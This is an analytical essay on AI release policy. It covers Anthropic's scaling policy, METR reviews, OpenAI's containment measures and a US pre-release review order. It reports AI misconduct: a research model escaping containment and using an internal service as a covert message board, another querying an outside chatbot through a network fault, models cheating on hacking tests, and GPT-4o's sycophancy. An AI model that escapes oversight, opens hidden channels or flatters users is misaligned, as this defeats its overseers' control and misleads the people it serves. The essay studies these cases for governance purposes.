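The risks of AI also do not always stay with the people who use it. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to the danger and bear most of it themselves, which is an important reason to let trials start if the regulator does not object within 30 days. An AI agent that escapes from a test can harm people who never agreed to the test, as the incident at Hugging Face showed. A small trial of a model is therefore comparable to a small drug trial only if the developer can contain the model. Responsibility is also more widely spread with AI, because one company may build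 a model, another may adapt it and a third may give it access to important systems.

The chemicals law is a closer comparison in some respects. People who never bought a chemical may breathe it at work or drink it in their water. EPA reviewers often have to infer the effects of a new chemical from similar ones, much as AI developers infer a model's risks from its predecessor. The EPA's experience suggests that allowing release when the agency hasn't responded will leave reviewers short of evidence, and that forbidding release until it responds will create a queue unless the agency has enough staff.

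An AI regulator would have fewer products to review than the EPA, which receives about 500 notices and exemption applications a year, because only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. *Certified Safe* cites the small number of companies and their similar development processes as reasons to think approval is feasible. But each review would be harder, and the companies also want to hire the experts who could do it.

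*Certified Safe* cites Carpenter and Ezell's work but bases its proposal mainly on aircraft certification. A regulator would first have to authorise the training of any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator and the company would agree on the requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The company would then run the experiments, and the regulator would decide whether the model met the requirements and set conditions for its use. This process suits a changing product better than a single examination before sale, and makes theft and unauthorised use inside the company harder. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them.

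*Certified Safe* supports the aviation model by citing a total of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. American regulators had certified the aircraft, but they had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in both crashes. An AI regulator that depended on developers for its tests and expertise could make the same mistake, even if no model could be released without its approval.

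## Anthropic's policy on inconclusive tests, 2023 to 2026

Drug and chemical companies need a regulator's decision before they can sell a new product, but AI developers have mostly written their own rules. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. At first, the company promised to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It now promises much less because it thinks a careful company that stopped alone might fall behind careless ones.

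### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy tied capability thresholds to sets of required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons, and it required stricter measures against misuse and theft than ASL-2. The company left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

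*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outran its safeguards. The promise amounted to a default halt for any model over a threshold, but it didn't settle what to do when it was unclear whether a model was over one.

Anthropic first relied on tests it had specified in advance. In October 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the same revision loosened the rule for models able to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Such models would need more testing but would no longer automatically need stronger safeguards, because Anthropic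 had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3.

The promise also had an exception for rivals' conduct, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The 2024 version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

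### The launch of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

The burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to rule danger out, as the 2024 version of the policy intended. When they couldn't, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to the model and still put it on sale. It already had classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and it had worked on security measures such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic would have halted the release only if the safeguards had not been ready.

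Safeguards can justify releasing a model that a company should otherwise hold. In the earlier example, an untested model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, L is 100, and the limit is about 1%. If filters prevent 60% of the harm and hardly inconvenience customers, L falls to 40 and the limit rises to about 2.4%, so the company can release the model.

This reasoning fails if the filters don't work as expected. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It then revised its past assessment of the chemical and biological risk. A company that adds safeguards because its tests are inconclusive therefore has to keep testing those safeguards after launch.

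Anthropic also set the requirements for ASL-3, and it loosened one on May 14, 2025, shortly before the launch. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk, since the main danger was that many users would get around the filters. That may be right, but a company is under less pressure to meet a requirement that it can change just before it applies.

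The policy did change what the company built. Karnofsky believes that without it, Anthropic's models would have been easier to trick into giving dangerous answers, because the work of preventing this involved many departments with other priorities. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months after the launch, Anthropic still could not make a strong case that the biological risk was either high or low. When it announced a new policy in February 2026, it called this problem a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much help in a laboratory. Anthropic had supported an extensive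 laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

Suppose a trial takes nine months and the company launches a stronger model every three. When the results arrive, customers are using a model three generations newer than the one tested. If the old model helped novices a lot, the new one probably does too, but the new one might also help them a lot even if the old one gave them little help. A slow trial can therefore support an objection to the current model more easily than an approval. Under a default halt, the evidence needed for release may always arrive too late, while under a default proceed, good evidence for an objection may arrive only after several models have gone on sale.

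Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In a February 2026 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) classified Claude Opus 4.6 as below this threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution, whereas in biology it had responded to doubt by applying the safeguards for a model over the threshold.

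The ambiguity also undermined Anthropic's plan to persuade governments and rival companies to act. Anthropic had hoped to convince them with evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, but inconclusive test results are unlikely to do that.

### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks after the Claude Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. By version 3.4, the main provisions were as follows:

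| What a model can do | What Anthropic undertakes alone | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply similar safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced groups |
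| Commit sabotage in a sensitive role | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that models won't make a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Complete set projects on security, monitoring and testing, with outside review | A strong argument covering hostile states, malicious staff and the models themselves |

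The recommendations keep the old burden of proof. Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, but it will not promise to wait until it can make them itself. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their precautions before going ahead. It promises no delay if a careless competitor is close behind or if nobody can tell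 how careful competitors are, so doubt about competitors now favours proceeding.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weak ones. Now it starts with weaker requirements for future models and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The safeguards already in place did not change.

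Three of the four revisions between April and July 2026 changed the wording of a capability threshold. The July revision covers a case where AI greatly speeds up research but progress from other sources slows, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the automated research threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the point where progress starts to accelerate dramatically. The policy also makes explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks that is right.

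### Risk Reports and who approves them

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must describe the possible routes to catastrophe, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, and the risk that remains after them. It must also state whether it thinks its models have crossed a threshold and whether they meet the industry recommendations, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. The old policy required Anthropic to keep risk below an acceptable level, whereas the new one allows it to report a significant risk openly and still proceed.

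Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it doesn't publish a Risk Report with each launch. If only its staff use a model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model may pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In the next Risk Report, it considers whether the decision to let staff use the model still looks reasonable. Outsiders may therefore learn the reasons for a decision only after the company has acted on it.

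Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still have to approve each Risk Report, so the company has kept part of a default halt. But they can now approve a model on inconclusive evidence if they think the benefits are large enough.

If the company thinks the industry's total risk is high and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to rivals' models, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval. This is the strictest gate left in the policy, but it applies only if Anthropic first concludes that the risk is high, so it would not apply if the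 company rated the risk too low.

### The competition argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused may lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

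The argument leaves out the benefits that a rival's model would provide. Take again the model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, but without the filters, and suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival will soon release a similar model with the same effects, whatever the company does. Holding the model then prevents only 30% of the harm, but it also loses only 30% of the benefits. Because both are reduced equally, the limit stays at 1%. Counting only the reduction in harm would raise the limit to about 3.2% and seem to justify release.

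Competition changes the answer only if the company's place at the frontier has value of its own. If keeping that place is worth half as much as a safe release, the limit rises to about 2.6% and the company should release the model. Anthropic believes its place is valuable because it lets the company do better safety research and influence other developers. This may be true, but any company would like to believe it. If several developers all reason this way, each can correctly claim that stopping alone would prevent little of the harm they cause together.

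Karnofsky also had reasons besides competition. He expected the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers. He thought Anthropic could achieve this in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards would be good enough. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Under a default halt, the people who judge the evidence need protection from the people who would lose by a halt, and both groups worked at Anthropic.

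He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone while the evidence is ambiguous. He thinks outsiders would be more likely to see it as a false alarm, and some rivals "not terribly far behind" would treat it as an opportunity. He prefers ambitious goals that staff think they can reach, just as a runner goes faster by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. His prediction about rivals is plausible, but Anthropic never tested it, because it dropped the promise before any model triggered a pause.

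### The charge of a broken promise

Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy rather negatively, because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception for rivals. Using the exception would have given it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. They think it is better for the company to admit that it won't pause than to leave a promise in place that it won't honour. But they worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without publishing anything like a Risk Report, and they note that Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest further commitments that Anthropic could make alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

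Mowshowitz also prefers an honest change to a silent one, but he accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for making the promise.

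Karnofsky replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he never expected it to produce a voluntary pause. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding. The dispute continued in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the new policy in a list of complaints about the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to other costly decisions, such as strict biology filters.

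The critics have the stronger argument about the promise's value. Anthropic could remove it without anyone else's consent, so it gave outsiders little assurance about what the company would do once stopping became expensive. This doesn't make the new policy worse for safety, since people might have relied on a promise that the company was going to break. For a default halt to survive competition, someone outside the company probably needs to enforce it, preferably on rivals too. Amodei himself has proposed mandatory testing.

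### METR's reviews of the evidence

Once a company no longer has to stop when evidence is inconclusive, outsiders depend more on how honestly and accurately it describes the risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support the conclusion in its first Risk Report that the risk from automated research was very low.

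In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It supported its claim that severe hidden misalignment was "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it had trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supported at most "unlikely", and two supported only "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. If models behaved well because they recognised tests, both the latest test results and the experience with earlier models could be misleading.

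METR's October review agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the conclusion may not hold for more capable models. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

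A METR team then began to receive better access, similar to an employee's, under an arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The first results still left a lot of doubt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster. Competition had thus limited what the public could learn about the risk and what Anthropic would promise to do about it.

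Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is too early to talk of auditors verifying companies' claims, because nobody has settled how to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. More access can't make up for the lack of a method. A company may also unintentionally train its models to do well on the tests it uses to check them.

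Anthropic's three doubtful cases would have had different results under strict versions of each default:

| Evidence | Default halt | Default proceed | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: staff can't show that biological risk is low | Hold until safeguards or new evidence make it low enough | Release without extra safeguards | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6: staff find it hard to rule out automated research | Hold until they can rule it out or show that the risk is contained | Release | Classified it as below the threshold and published a sabotage report |
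| July 2026 models: a reviewer thinks risk is low but can't rule out misalignment | Depends on what the company must show | Continue using them | Rated the risk low |

The outcome of the July case depends on how the standard is worded. The models' limited abilities might be enough if Anthropic had to show only that catastrophe was unlikely, but METR's review would count as a refusal if Anthropic had to confidently rule out misalignment. Under a default proceed, METR would have no grounds to object, because its best guess was that the risk was low. In any case, the review appeared more than three months after July 15, the date for which Anthropic had assessed its models, so it could not have served as a gate before their first use.

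### The pauses of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, so that staff could improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, although Amodei had been calling for a slowdown.

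Anthropic's pause on general release of new frontier models, also from November, will last until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is a default halt at the last gate, but Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, as it decided what ASL-3 required in 2025.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This puts a gate inside the company, where a powerful model could speed up the development of its successors. If the research starts automatically on the fifteenth day, the rule is a default proceed with a waiting period. In that case, it will help only if someone uses the two weeks to test the model and has the power to extend the wait. Two weeks is enough for quick tests but not for the slow studies Anthropic needed in biology.

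In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. If that is right, Anthropic gains six weeks for safety work and loses little ground to its rivals, but the rest of the world gets hardly any extra time to prepare. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. A delay that sets Anthropic back so little is a weak test of whether it would pause if that meant falling behind.

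## Can a release be reversed?

If Anthropic's training delay turns out to have been unnecessary, the company can resume in January having lost about six weeks. A company that releases a dangerous model can recover only if somebody detects the fault, the company can withdraw the model, and somebody can repair the harm done in the meantime. A default proceed is much safer when all three conditions hold.

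### Detection, withdrawal and repair

Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100, spread evenly over a year of use, and releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 1. As in the earlier example, 2% of models are dangerous, so a company that could never withdraw a model after release should hold an untested one.

Now suppose that the company notices 90% of dangerous models after a tenth of the year, withdraws them at once, and can repair half of the harm they have done. The average loss from a dangerous model falls to 14.5. Of this, 10 comes from models that nobody notices and 4.5 from the rest. The company should then release the untested model. The table shows what happens if one condition fails or weakens:

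| Situation | Average loss | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Untested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 14.5 | 6.5% | Release |
| The company notices only half of dangerous models | 52.5 | 1.9% | Hold |
| The company can't withdraw the model | 55 | 1.8% | Hold |
| Nobody can repair the harm | 19 | 5% | Release |

Repair matters least here because the harm builds up slowly and withdrawal is quick. If all the harm happened on the first day, as it might if someone used the model to attack a power grid, withdrawal would prevent none of it and repair would be the only remedy.

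David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why technologies are often hard to correct, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

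Either side can use the dilemma. An advocate of a default halt will want to act while control is easy, and an advocate of a default proceed will reply that nobody yet knows what to control. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later and technologies that stay easy to control. An AI developer following this advice would release a model in a form it can withdraw, and pay people to look for faults while withdrawal is still easy.

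### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, shows how well reversal can work and what it leaves undone. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

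Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests the company used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talk to each new model, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over their impression and launched the update.

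The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Staff watched user feedback and other signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

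The burden of proof moved several times:

| Step | Who had to persuade the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and user trial | The launch team, on the qualities the tests measured | The figures looked good |
| Decision to launch | Testers who thought something was off | They had only an impression, and the launch went ahead |
| First weekend of use | Anyone who wanted the update withdrawn | Feedback and usage persuaded the company by Sunday |
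| Later launches, as OpenAI promised in May 2025 | The launch team, which needs explicit approval of the model's behaviour | Testers' doubts can block a launch even when the figures look good |

OpenAI already had tests that could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block launches. In effect, the company had a default halt for the dangers it had listed and a default proceed for everything else. Its promise extends the default halt to behaviour such as deception and unreliability, but is vague about how much evidence is needed to block a launch. A company that blocks every launch when one tester feels uneasy will release very little, so somebody still has to judge how much unease justifies a halt.

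The fault was easy to detect because flattery appears in ordinary conversations and many users find it irritating. The update was also easy to withdraw because the previous version was ready and the new one was only days old. Repairing any harm to users was harder. OpenAI said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If bad advice had led one in 100,000 of them to do something they regretted, that would be 5,000 people, and restoring the old model would not have helped them. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had little reason to suspect that the advice had changed.

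In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which made unauthorised behaviour a greater worry, and the head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay is consistent with the 2025 promise, but the promise may not have been the reason, since OpenAI had paused its most advanced training the week before and was under public pressure to slow down.

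### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that paying customers protested and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some had grown attached to the model. The April update had exaggerated its people-pleasing manner.

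By August 2025, GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for about fifteen months and had become the status quo, so OpenAI had to justify taking it away. The protest against its removal doesn't prove that users had a status quo bias, because they may have thought GPT-4o was better for their purposes. OpenAI was also replacing an old product, and it might not have brought the model back if the model had been dangerous. Still, a safety team that wants to withdraw a popular model should expect users to complain loudly.

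OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. By then the company had improved the personality of its newer models and given users more control over tone. The withdrawal took six months from the first attempt, compared with about a day for the April rollback, and it was still incomplete because outside developers could use GPT-4o in their own software. A company that may need to withdraw a model quickly should therefore keep a replacement ready that its users will accept.

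### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. A developer that serves a model this way can add a filter or switch the model off for everyone at once. Others can also force the developer to withdraw a model, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on their own machines. If the developer later finds a fault, it can remove the download page and offer a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Paul Roetzer of Marketing AI Institute, an education company, said of the GPT-4o fault, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back."

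Publishing weights also makes misuse harder to detect, because the developer doesn't see how people use their copies. The developer can't filter dangerous answers either, and people can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. These changes move the model towards the rows of the table where the company should hold it, which supports a default halt for publishing weights even where a default proceed is reasonable for serving the same model.

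A developer can serve a model for a few months first and publish the weights only if no serious fault appears. This would catch a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but not a danger that arises only after someone removes the safeguards. To find those dangers, the developer has to remove the safeguards itself and test the model before publishing. Publishing also has benefits that serving doesn't, because outside researchers can examine the weights in detail and users don't have to fear that a company will take the model away. These benefits justify accepting a higher probability of danger, but they don't make a bad release easier to undo.

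Switching off a served model may not remove all of the danger. A rival may already have trained its own model on the original's answers, a practice called distillation, or a thief may have stolen the weights.

### Harm before release

A gate at public release can't stop harm from a model that never reaches it. The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly involved a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards. The model wrote files to an internal service that OpenAI used to fetch software components. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart then used the service as a message board, and the model reached the internet through it. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

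Models that staff use for ordinary work can also do harm. At OpenAI, such a model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Staff can switch the model off quickly, but they would still have to find and undo any changes it had made to code, and they couldn't make confidential data secret again if the model had sent it to an outsider.

Some of OpenAI's rules still focus on the last gate, external release. The risk procedures in its Frontier Governance Framework apply to externally deployed models. They apply to internal models only in some cases, for risks from models that get around human oversight. A company could follow such rules and still have no gate for a research model.

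### OpenAI's earlier gates

OpenAI added controls during training over the following months. In early August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Doubt about a model had now led OpenAI to stop some of the work on it as well as strengthen safeguards.

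OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company planned to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. It expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

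The same announcement contains a default halt for individual alerts. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that the model has done anything wrong.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026) then announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release, partly because of a test based on the July incident. Researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never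 did. This is good evidence about that kind of cheating, but a test based on a past incident may miss other kinds of failure.

On September 20 another research model, working on a training task that involved searching for information, used a fault in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after that, five times as long as the August rule allows for the most serious alerts. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers of the network.

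OpenAI reported that these pauses were very expensive and delayed its research, but it could restart the work once it had better controls. Stopping a training run by mistake is usually easier to undo than letting a model attack an outsider, so the case for a default halt is strong here even if an attack is unlikely.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now lets the company stop its research models faster. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. If Control Room fails, model output stops too, so the system halts by default.

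The 35 seconds start counting from when someone decides to stop the job. If staff spent most of the 2.5 hours in September working out what had happened, Control Room would have saved little time. A fast switch helps much more when the staff who can use it follow a rule like the one for unresolved alerts.

By November OpenAI had a safety review at both later steps. Before a model leaves its isolated environment for staff use, the company tests whether it respects restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. A model that writes down its intention to cheat, for example, is easier to monitor than one that hides it. OpenAI also replays past coding sessions to see how the new model would have behaved. Before public release it runs further tests and automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for the most capable models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release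 if the evidence falls short of its standard.

The gate for training is less settled. OpenAI wants documentation, ideally a full safety case, before a frontier training run continues, but it is still working on the framework for that documentation. Until it finishes, outsiders can't tell how weak the documentation would have to be for OpenAI to stop a run.

### Who can keep the gate shut

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already had a gate during development, but only for the most dangerous models. Models at the High threshold needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and models at the Critical threshold also needed them during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. This rule did not stop work on the research model in the July incident, which had not been designated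 Critical; Astra was the first model to be.

OpenAI's framework closely tracks a type of danger only if its severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a sensible way to decide where to put the strictest gate. But GPT-4o's flattery fell outside these categories, and the testers who noticed it had no comparable rule to support them.

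Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend holding a model, but OpenAI's leaders could release it anyway, subject to oversight by a board committee. Under the November arrangements, a review can stop a model at more points. The advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee still has oversight.

The advisory group has more power over disclosure than it had over release under the 2025 framework, which only let it advise on whether to release a model. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an account of a safety incident, such as a model escaping, and if staff disagree, the group decides.

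## The United States government's 30-day review of new models

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of their own release rules and can loosen them. In June 2026 President Trump set up a government review that was, on paper, voluntary. He invited developers to show officials their most capable models before release, and expressly declined to create a licence. Within four weeks his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. Critics on the left and the right questioned whether the review was voluntary, and some called it a licensing system.

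### What the order provides

The order grew out of Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Attackers could use such a model to break into banks and hospitals, but defenders who got it first could find and repair the same flaws. The government therefore had a good reason to want early access, even if it never meant to refuse a release.

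Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would receive the model early.

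The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so the public may wait longer than that. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer may offer five days or none. The order sets no standard for a model to meet and gives reviewers no power to stop a release. By contrast, the FDA can put a first human drug trial on hold during its own 30-day review. The order is an even weaker form of default proceed than notification with a waiting period, because the developer doesn't have to notify anyone.

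One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause gives officials no new power to license models, but it doesn't remove any power they already had. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which included export controls.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warned that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short.

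### Bargaining over 90, 30 and 14 days

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that a draft from May allowed a review of up to 90 days instead of 30. Like the signed order, the draft made the review voluntary and included a statement that it did not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies reportedly wanted about 14 days, according to PixelMind AI's *Trump's AI Executive Order Lands Thursday With a 90-Day Pre-Release Window*, citing Axios.

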